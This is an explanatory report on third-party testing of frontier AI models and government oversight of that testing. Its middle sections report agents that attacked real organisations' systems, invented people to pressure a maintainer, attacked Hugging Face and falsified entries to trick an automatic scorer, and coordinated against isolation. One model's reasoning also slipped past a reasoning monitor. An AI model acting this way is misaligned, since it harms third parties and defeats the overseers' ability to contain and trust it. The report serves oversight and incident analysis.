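- **Transcript review.** It states how many transcripts people and automated tools read, and what they found in the way of refusals, tool faults, cheating and signs that the model recognised the test.
- **Baselines.** It separates measured human times from estimates, and compares models only where they had the same tasks and budget.
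- **Missing information.** It lists what the auditor asked for and did not get, such as the model's raw reasoning.
- **Conclusion.** It is no broader than the evidence. For the April test it could read: "With up to 100 million tokens, this version took over a small, undefended network from the inside in 3 of 10 runs (95% interval 11–60%). We did not test it against active defenders, and a larger budget would probably improve the result."

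## Protecting secrets and containing tests

Outside testing creates two security problems. A test may expose secrets held by the developer, the agency or the auditor. The model can also do damage. Testers often switch off its safeguards and tell it to attack a simulated network, and it may reach a real one. Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each disclosed that this had happened in their tests.

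### Who fears which leak

Developers worry most about a model's weights and the code that runs it. Both are expensive to produce and valuable to a thief, so developers rarely let either leave the company. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights just to keep its test questions secret.

Agencies worry that a test could reveal their intelligence. If officials know that a particular group is trying to make a particular toxin, a realistic test will include the steps where that group is stuck, so anyone who reads the questions learns what the government knows. The developer cannot write such a test itself. According to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026), testing for national security risks depends on expertise that only bodies such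 as CAISI and UK AISI, and the agencies they work with, have.

Auditors have two reasons to protect their test questions. First, a good set of questions on growing a pathogen, with correct answers, would help someone trying to grow one. Second, auditors need to keep the questions out of models' training data. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and others, which found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of roughly half of the 31 models it examined. An evaluator who tests a model through the normal API sends every question to the developer in readable form, and a log file containing those questions can accidentally end up in the next model's training data.

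### Contracts, premises and clearances

The simplest protection is a contract. Non-disclosure terms forbid the auditor from sharing confidential information, and "zero-logging" terms forbid the developer from storing the auditor's questions. Contracts work fairly well when the auditor only has to read something. For example, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, it received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version.

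Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), who work at Google, write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that contracts and zero-logging have long kept outsiders' questions confidential. But the evaluator has to trust that these protections are working. If an engineer copies a log by mistake, the evaluator will probably never find out, and a contract offers a remedy only for leaks that someone discovers.

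An auditor can also work on the developer's premises, as METR did at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The developer's records stay in the building, and its staff are there to explain them. This protects the developer's secrets much better than the auditor's, because all the auditor's questions run on the developer's machines. Working on-site therefore suits an inspection of logs better than a test with secret questions.

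Classified facilities and vetted staff mainly protect the agency. CAISI's agreements allow classified testing, so people with security clearance can ask a model questions based on intelligence without sending them to the developer's ordinary systems. But the agency has fewer experts to choose from, because a small testing firm may have only one virologist with a clearance, or none. Outside experts also can't check results they are not allowed to see. The developer has to trust the government with a copy of the model or a secure connection to one.

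The model can instead stay with the developer while the auditor works remotely. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) discusses the safeguards this arrangement needs to protect both the evaluator and the developer's data. Software can now provide some of these safeguards.

### How PySyft lets evaluators use data they cannot see

CAISI and OpenMined will use PySyft, OpenMined's open-source program, in their joint research on confidential evaluations, and the findings will inform voluntary standards, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). The announcement does not describe a procedure, but OpenMined's pilots of PySyft with other agencies and developers show how such a test works.

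In the simplest case, only one side has a secret. The owner loads confidential information onto a server, and an outside researcher sends it a question without seeing the information, as the UK government's *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft* explains. OpenMined used PySyft to investigate a non-public training dataset held by the research group EleutherAI, according to OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*. An agency could perhaps use the same method to check whether a developer's training data includes instructions for making pathogens. The answers can reveal part of a secret, so OpenMined's tools also use differential privacy, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025). This technique adds random noise to results so that they reveal less about any single record.

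When an evaluator with secret questions tests a secret model, both sides need protection, and neither will want to use the other's server. They can use a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts the data in its memory so that even the company that owns the machine cannot read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a key. The chip uses the key to sign a "hash" of the software it is running, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. Both sides can compare this hash with the one they expect before they send anything. Trask and colleagues describe a test in seven steps:

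1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the questions and the code that asks them.
2. One of them rents and starts an enclave. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers over it.
3. Each side asks the enclave for its signed hash and checks that it is running the agreed software.
4. If necessary, each side supplies a mock version of its secret, such as a few invented questions, so that the other can write code to fit it.
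5. Each side uploads its real secret and its code over an encrypted connection. It can black out parts of the code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each side reads and approves the other's code. A program checks that the blacked-out parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
7. Once both sides have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever they agreed should have it.

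OpenMined tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and UK AISI, using GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset as stand-ins for real secrets. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the whole process took 28 minutes, but transferring the data and running the test took little more than one. The participants spent the rest of the time agreeing on the code and approving it, although they were all on the same call. With real secrets, lawyers and security staff would have to approve it too.

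In 2026 Google DeepMind supplied the secret weights of its model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite for testing. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, tested the model with unpublished questions on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. The questions came from MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a test with its own questions. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

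### What PySyft cannot protect against

An enclave is secure only if the cloud company and the chip maker do not work together to break it. In the 2026 pilots, Google was both the cloud company and the developer, so AVERI was hiding its questions from the company that provided the computer. Google's services also signed and verified the report meant to prove which software was running. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this means an evaluator has to trust Google more. An agency could reduce the problem by renting the enclave from a company with no stake in the result.

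AVERI also could not inspect all the code, because Gemini relied on Google's own functions and the team decided that replacing them with open-source ones would take too much engineering. AVERI accepted this limit, but an agency with classified questions might reasonably refuse, because code it cannot read could hide a leak.

Earlier hardware enclaves had flaws that could expose their data, including side channels, which are indirect clues such as how long a computation takes. The 2026 pilot used a single graphics chip, but the largest models need many, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between chips could reveal details of the model.

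Encryption also does not show whether the developer supplied the right model. The hash identifies the software, but the weights arrive as secret data, so a developer could upload a safer version than the one it sells. To check for this, the evaluator could ask both versions some harmless questions and compare the answers. PySyft also can't stop the evaluator's employees from leaking the test questions.

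Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could help contain a model during a cyber test. If the model altered its test environment, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would stop. That check alone would not have prevented the incidents that Anthropic and UK AISI reported in 2026, because the models in those tests used internet connections that were already open.

### The tests that reached real systems

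After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own cyber evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models got into the systems of real organisations. The models were working on capture-the-flag challenges in an environment belonging to the security firm Irregular. In the most serious incident, the model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

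Both companies were responsible, as Anthropic concedes. They had misunderstood each other, so Anthropic told the models that they had no internet connection when Irregular's environment had a working one. Anthropic had also supplied the models without the filters that normally block attacks. Checking the connection more carefully and monitoring the runs live could have prevented the incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* points out that no independent regulator checks whether such environments are safe.

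Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. It revised this view in September, when it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had disregarded considerable evidence that it was on the real internet (Anthropic, 2026). When researchers reran the model from points in the middle of the incident and made it clearer that the targets were real, it kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped by itself during the original test but continued in most reruns. Testers therefore cannot rely on a model to notice a mistake in the set-up and stop.

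UK AISI ran its own environment and had deliberately opened it to the internet. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. UK AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it believes some of the attempts came close to succeeding. The agents did not break out of the institute's sandboxes, the isolated environments where it runs tests, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also notes.

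Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). This suggests that Mythos 5 was more prone to such behaviour, but the runs were not independent, which weakens the comparison. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. The set-up also contributed, because in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. But agents sometimes went outside the test even when they had the instructions they needed to solve it.

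### How late others can hear of an incident

The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July happened in April. Anthropic notified two of the affected organisations on 27 July but could not reach the third. The two it reached had not noticed anything. A government that relies on victims to report such break-ins might therefore never learn of them.

Anthropic took even longer to find a fourth incident, from January. Its first search relied on an AI agent that missed a set of transcripts, and staff came across them only in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. When a developer assures an agency that nothing else happened, the agency should ask which records the developer searched and how.

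Other testers need early warning too. Anthropic saw the first signs of trouble on 23 July and had identified the three incidents by the next day. UK AISI's incident began on 25 July and involved Mythos 5, one of the models in Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic's published account mentions notices to Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, but none to other testers before it went public on 30 July. If UK AISI had no private warning, a call from Anthropic on 24 July might have prevented the incident. UK AISI could also have acted on OpenAI's public disclosure three days earlier. The institute admits it was too slow to reconsider the risk of open internet access as models became more capable.

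### What Anthropic and UK AISI changed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It soon resumed internal ones, but external tests of unreleased models remained suspended for "several weeks", until the end of August, Reuters reported. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept the conditions it published in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

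By default, the test environment must connect only to the model, and the tester must verify this before every evaluation. The tester should then have the model try to escape, under close supervision, before the real runs begin. The tester should also confirm that each task can be solved, because agents that cannot complete a task often look for a way outside it.

The instructions must state what the model may attack, and they should give orders rather than describe the environment. "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open. If the tester instead writes "You do not have internet access", the open connection makes that false, and the model may mistake real systems for part of the exercise.

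During the test, a monitor has to follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the run if the model goes outside its limits. Anthropic tried several monitors on the July incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but a monitor that reviewed the reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. This is a good reason to watch network traffic as well, since a connection to a real address is evidence regardless of what the model writes.

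If an evaluation needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes wrong. The precaution is sensible, but it gives a developer some influence over how a government agency tests its model.

UK AISI staff must now justify internet access for each test. The institute is adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges, monitors that can block an action as it happens, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. It is also searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour. These controls may make the tests less realistic. Testers could copy common tools into the environment in advance, though they would not foresee every tool a model might use. Irregular began its own investigation of the incidents in its environment.

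### Duties before a test starts

The incidents suggest a few duties that the parties should agree in writing before a test begins:

- The agency decides whether the test needs internet access and which of its secrets the auditor may see. It makes one organisation responsible for the environment, and specifies whom that organisation must tell about an incident and within how many hours.
- The auditor checks from inside the environment that the network is closed, and confirms that each task has a permitted solution. It gives someone the authority to stop a run at any time and stores the logs where the model cannot change them.
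- The developer tells the auditor which safeguards are off and what misbehaviour it has already seen from the model. It keeps the ability to cut off access, and warns everyone who is testing the same model on the day it discovers an incident.

### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was responsible for the test environment in the Hugging Face incident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models also compromised parts of its own research systems. OpenAI investigated this itself but also let in outside investigators, whose findings appeared in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

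The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They had to request data because they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated. OpenAI told METR that it had closed the model to its own researchers too.

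On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out that the set might be incomplete, OpenAI supplied a much larger one. To test the new set, the investigators drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the main message board. An agency could use the same method to check a company's selection of records without seeing the whole archive.

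METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been looking more for clues about how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it, than for the answers themselves. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks they could not solve as intended. Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment.

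About 7% of the transcripts contained entries the agents had falsified. All the cases METR found were small trials, and the agents' reasoning indicated that the entries were meant to fool the scorer rather than people. METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler cases, which is a serious limitation for an inquiry based on transcripts.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to seven questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators therefore could not examine similar message boards that agents had used since May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, or OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs. METR could explain much of what the agents did and why, but it could not tell a government whether the same thing was likely to happen again. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should also establish whether particular training runs caused the behaviour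 and whether the developer's remedies would work.

The investigators also relied heavily on AI, because many transcripts were millions of tokens long. They used agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators' agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and METR cannot rule out that they misled it. Using another company's model might have reduced that risk, but it could have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor. Investigators could avoid sending records to a competitor by running a model with published weights on the developer's premises.

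OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. METR stated that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. This statement helps readers who cannot see the original, though they have to trust METR's judgement of what was important.

Anthropic has since given METR broader terms for investigating four incidents at Anthropic. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. These terms should let METR look for a wider pattern, which it could not do at OpenAI. An agency that commissions a similar inquiry should ask for at least as much access and choose the dates and questions itself.

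## How agencies act on findings and what they publish

After an auditor reports, the agency decides what to do about the model and whom to tell. Suppose a contractor finds, a month before a release, that a model's filters often let through requests for help attacking a common type of hospital software. The agency's own testers first repeat some of the runs to check whether a fault in the contractor's set-up caused the result. They then check whether models already on sale give the same help, because holding back a new model achieves little if criminals can use an old one. If the result is confirmed and existing models don't give the same help, officials compare the finding with the threshold they set before the test.

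The developer can then repair the filters privately, delay the release, or restrict it to certain customers. The government can warn hospitals, decide not to buy the model, or issue a legal order. Officials may want several of these outcomes, but the agency that commissioned the test can bring about only some of them.

| Outcome | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private fix by the developer | Reports the weakness, and the developer decides | Reports the weakness, and the developer decides | Can ask informally, with the Commission's legal powers in reserve |
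| Delayed or restricted release | Supplies evidence to the White House and other departments | Advises ministers and the developer | Prepares a request that the Commission can make formally |
| Warning to defenders | Can publish, alone or with the NSA and CISA | Can publish, and works with the NCSC | Can inform member states through the AI Board |
| Procurement decision | Supplies test methods to the buyers | Can advise departments | Can advise, but has no special role under the AI Act |
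| Legal order | Has no such power, though the Commerce Department can use export controls | Has no such power | Prepares measures and fines for the Commission to impose |

### Private fixes

In 2025 CAISI and UK AISI looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's products, and both companies published accounts of the work that September. CAISI reported two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI responded with engineering fixes and further training of its filters, but did not say how long the repairs took overall. Anthropic described several weaknesses the agencies had found in its filters, including one that led it to redesign part of its safeguards. It did not say how many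 weaknesses they found in total or how long the repairs took.

These accounts are good evidence that private reporting can work, but weaker evidence of how often it does, because companies are more likely to publicise weaknesses they have repaired. The one-day figure also covers only two flaws in one product. A flaw in ordinary software usually has a definite repair, but an attacker can try to get past an AI system's improved filter by rephrasing the request. The agency should therefore have the auditor retest the system with new examples as well as those in the report.

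Neither agency could have forced the companies to act. NIST describes the improvements resulting from CAISI's agreements as voluntary. A private fix also works only if the developer still controls the model. If the developer has already published the weights, users can keep running the old version, and the agency can do little except warn people.

### Delayed and restricted releases

A developer that cannot fix a weakness before the release date can delay the release or sell the model only to customers it trusts. OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 only to trusted customers in June 2026, after the administration asked it to. According to Transformer, CAISI played only a minor role in that decision, although testing such models is its job.

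It is hard to tell how voluntary such a restriction is if the government could impose a penalty instead. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), five senators asked what legal authority officials rely on when they tell a company, formally or informally, to change a model or risk an export control. They also asked how the administration records these requests. Without a record, a company that agreed to a change by phone would have nothing to challenge, and the agency's testers might never learn whether their evidence contributed to the request.

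### Warnings to defenders

On 23 July 2026 the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released the model a week earlier and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Defenders therefore had a few days' notice before anyone could run a copy without Moonshot's supervision.

According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts (95% Wilson interval of about 2–40%). Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. On 41 separate tasks based on flaws in the software that powers Chrome, it never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so in 20 cases on average. A hospital's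 security staff could conclude that the model threatens small, poorly defended networks, and that they should fix known weaknesses before worrying about new ones.

Some warnings have to stay private at first. If a model finds an unknown flaw in hospital software during a test, the agency should tell the software's maker before it tells the hospitals, because a public notice would also alert criminals before a fix exists. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends a similar division for incidents in which a model acts without instruction. Its last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

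### Procurement decisions

A government can also use findings to choose AI models for its own staff. On 18 March 2026, CAISI signed a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government. The agreement covers USAi, a platform where federal agencies can try out and adopt AI systems, according to CAISI (2026).

Under the agreement, CAISI helps the GSA and its partner agencies develop ways to evaluate a model's performance, security and functions in the work their staff do. CAISI and the GSA will produce guidelines for assessing a system before an agency adopts it, and tools for measuring how it performs afterwards. For example, if a benefits office wanted a model to read letters from the public, its testers could hide an instruction in a letter. They could then see whether the model obeys it and reveals another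 claimant's records, which a general test of hacking skill would not show.

The GSA and the agencies still make the purchase. CAISI supplies methods, and its announcement does not mention any power to veto a purchase. A developer that wants federal customers still has a commercial reason to fix weaknesses that these tests reveal. Procurement is much less useful for preventing misuse, because criminals can still use a model that an agency has rejected.

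### Legal orders

The European Commission has the clearest powers to order changes. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it may request measures from the provider of a general-purpose model "where necessary and appropriate". It can ask the provider to comply with its duties under the Act, or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can also ask the provider to take measures to reduce that risk.

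The AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of one of the most capable models offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter. In the hospital case, a developer might promise to strengthen its filters within two weeks and let an auditor repeat the test. This would probably suit both sides better than a withdrawal, if the Office had enough skilled staff to judge the result.

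A provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request under Article 93 can be fined under Article 101. The maximum is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €100 million up to €15 million. The same maximum applies to breaking the Act's rules for general-purpose models, giving the Commission misleading information or refusing access for an evaluation. The Commission must let the company respond to its preliminary findings before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

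The Commission does not appear to have used either article by October 2026. It had sent safety questions to developers, but these belong to a much earlier stage.

The United States has no comparable law for AI models, but on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to similar effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone. Senators wrote that the administration had cited an undisclosed security concern, which was later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's refusals. The department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again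 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Four members of the House, two from each party, understood it to be an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a particular company that it needs an export licence for a particular item. In their own letter, published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), they asked whether the department had followed the consultation process that the law requires for controls on emerging technologies. They also asked which officials, contractors or outside evaluators had prepared the technical evidence, whether other models had the same weakness, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix it first.

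Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", LBC reported. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but outsiders could not test the argument without knowing the standard. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and its director was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities. According to Transformer, these evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a contest between the president's advisers.

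The American order took effect within hours, while the Commission might need weeks or months to evaluate a model and hear the company. That speed could matter a great deal in an emergency. But the order also cut off people who were using the models to find and repair flaws in their own systems, and fixing the jailbreak might have been enough.

### The arguments over publication

The June order shows why the public might want to see an agency's findings. Customers around the world lost access to two products for up to 18 days, and neither they nor Congress could judge whether the evidence justified the order or whether the government was treating Anthropic like its competitors. If the department had published even a short account of the tests, outside experts could have looked for the same weakness in other models.

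Publication also lets other scientists find mistakes. UK AISI has described its cyber range tests in enough detail for readers to see their limits. Senator Ted Budd argued in a letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) that published findings help later researchers and the whole field of testing. He added that CAISI's reports on security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, helped businesses avoid unsafe products. Few businesses could have run those tests themselves.

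The main argument against publication is that it may help attackers. Criminals could learn from a full report on the hospital software which requests get past the filters and what the model can do with them. Even a brief result could help them choose a model. CAISI (2026) reported in July that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable model with published weights at its release, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks. But skilled criminals can compare models themselves, and most hospitals cannot, so publishing a result without the methods of attack probably helps defenders more than attackers.

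An agency that tests by agreement with developers also has to consider how they will react. A company embarrassed by a public report could offer a shorter test next time, or none. There is little evidence that this happens. In September 2026 UK AISI published its finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out attacks without permission, and it later tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off, so OpenAI evidently kept cooperating. But UK AISI negotiates what it can publish, and it may have left out what OpenAI would have objected to most.

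One compromise between secrecy and full publication is to write a full confidential report and a public summary. The confidential report goes to the developer and the agency, and includes the transcripts, the requests that got past the filters and any intelligence behind the test. The summary covers the test's conditions, its results and whether a repair worked. It should also name the kinds of information the agency has held back. If the details are dangerous only until the developer makes a repair, the agency can set a date for releasing more.

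Both institutes already publish some results in combined form. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines results from two years of testing, starting in November 2023, in what the institute calls its first public analysis of trends. The Kimi K3 assessment names the Chinese models but gives the American models' results on The Last Ones as a group average. Such averages protect developers and still show where the field is heading, but a customer cannot use them to choose between two products.

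Someone outside the agency must also be able to compare the summary with the full report, or officials could leave out inconvenient findings. The five senators suggested one method when they asked the administration for an unclassified answer with a classified annex where necessary. Members of Congress could then read the sensitive part without making it public. The administration has been reluctant to release even its general rules for testing. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, it declined to hand over key documents on the voluntary framework, despite a September agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act.

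### CAISI's public reports and the June instruction

CAISI used to publish its assessments of Chinese models regularly. It reported on DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, and evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, in between. Judging by NIST's list of its publications up to May 2026, its detailed public reports on American models seem to date from 2024, before it changed its name. CAISI has therefore long been more open about foreign models than about those it tests by agreement.

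The White House began to intervene in April 2026, when it asked Collin Burns to resign after four days as director. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's dispute with Anthropic, his former employer, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Hindustan Times. On 5 May CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Within a week the announcement disappeared from the Commerce Department's website without explanation, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The Journal's unnamed sources said White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished the executive order on model testing.

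In June, the same article reported, again citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government put the order into effect. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was working closely together. CAISI continued to test models internally. According to the article, some officials saw the instruction as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over testing, and OpenAI was among the companies that urged the administration to preserve CAISI's role.

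CAISI soon published again, releasing its GLM-5.2 findings on 17 July with a 21-page report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed on 23 July, and the two institutes updated it on 12 August. Both assessments came out before the White House announced that its testing framework was complete. Officials may have lifted the instruction early, or they may never have meant it to cover Chinese models. In October CAISI also helped write the practices for handling incidents.

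The public record after June is still thin. A mid-November copy of NIST's list of AI news shows no model assessment later than the one of Kimi K3, but the list leaves out GLM-5.2 and may be missing another report too. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* stated in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That was too broad a description of the months since June, though it may be accurate for the centre's model assessments since the summer.

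Chris Fall, who had replaced Burns, resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure but gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director.

On 26 June, Senator Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible alongside the NSA's classified work. On 3 August, the five senators asked what part CAISI, the NSA and other agencies play in decisions about models, and whether independent experts can help design the government's tests. On 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department to justify the directors' departures, the deleted announcement and the blocked reports.

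Khanna (2026) was also concerned by reports that CAISI's latest evaluations no longer covered Chinese models' censorship and agreement with the Communist Party's positions. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to examine both and publish the results as appropriate. The main findings on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 fit his complaint, since they deal with capabilities and safeguards. His suggestion that the White House had ousted both directors is less well supported, because he wrote in the same letter that Fall had resigned.

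### CAISI's ties to the White House

In October the news site The Information, citing a White House official, reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The report, summarised in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, also cited a senior Commerce official who said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

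Critics fear that political officials could alter or soften findings to please the AI industry. The Associated Press did not report a case of this happening, but an informal arrangement would make one hard to detect because there may be no written record of who asked for a change. The danger is also greater at an agency with an acting director and no legal duty to publish.

Others argue that closer ties could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The June order supports this argument somewhat, because CAISI tested a model and then had little influence on what the government did with it. The White House official quoted by The Information attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. If CAISI's staff could explain a test directly to decision-makers, the decision-makers might at least learn whether a jailbreak was narrow and how quickly the developer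 could fix it.

UK AISI shows that an agency can be close to political leaders and still publish. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, yet the institute has continued to release results that developers might have preferred to keep private. It also has far more money and staff than CAISI, so its political ties may not be the only reason for its influence.

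Most of CAISI's money would have to come from Congress. A draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million for the centre, but it stalled over a provision to override state laws. A smaller bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish CAISI in law, raise its authorised funding to $20 million and commission a study on moving it out of NIST. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State. A legal mandate would make it harder for a White House to sideline the centre. To protect the centre's findings as well, Congress could require it to send each full report to the relevant committees and the White House at the same time.

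## Auditors' independence from the companies they examine

Political pressure is the main threat to the independence of a public agency such as CAISI. An outside auditor is more exposed to pressure from the developer, which may have hired it, paid it and supplied the model. An agency can judge an auditor's independence by asking who chose the auditor, who paid, who set the scope, who controlled access, and who could block publication. Officials can check most of the answers in contracts and accounts.

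### How pressure works without bad faith

Suppose three honest auditors test a developer's filter with different methods and estimate that it lets through 1%, 2% and 4% of dangerous requests. The developer's own estimate is 1%, so its staff may sincerely think the first auditor is the most competent and hire that one for the next model. The company's choice of auditor would then have produced a low figure without anyone asking for one.

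An audit's result depends on many small judgements, and money affects them. An auditor that gets half its income from the developer has a reason to prefer the least serious interpretation of an ambiguous test run, and may do so without noticing.

Even a careful auditor can miss problems that fall outside the scope of its audit. OpenAI may have had practical reasons for limiting METR's Hugging Face inquiry, such as speed, but the limits kept METR from examining OpenAI's repairs.

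A developer has influence even over an auditor it does not pay, because only the developer can provide access to its unreleased models. An auditor who embarrasses the company may worry about losing access to the next model. NPR found that evaluators work without uniform rules and have much less power than the companies. Concern for good relations influenced some of METR's decisions in the pilot for its Frontier Risk Report.

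If a developer controls which audit reports are published, the public can be misled even if every report is honest. Suppose a developer receives ten reports, six favourable and four critical. It approves all six favourable reports but only one critical report, because the other three describe weaknesses in too much detail. The public then sees six favourable reports out of seven, or 86%, when the share among all ten is 60%.

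### Anthropic's three tiers

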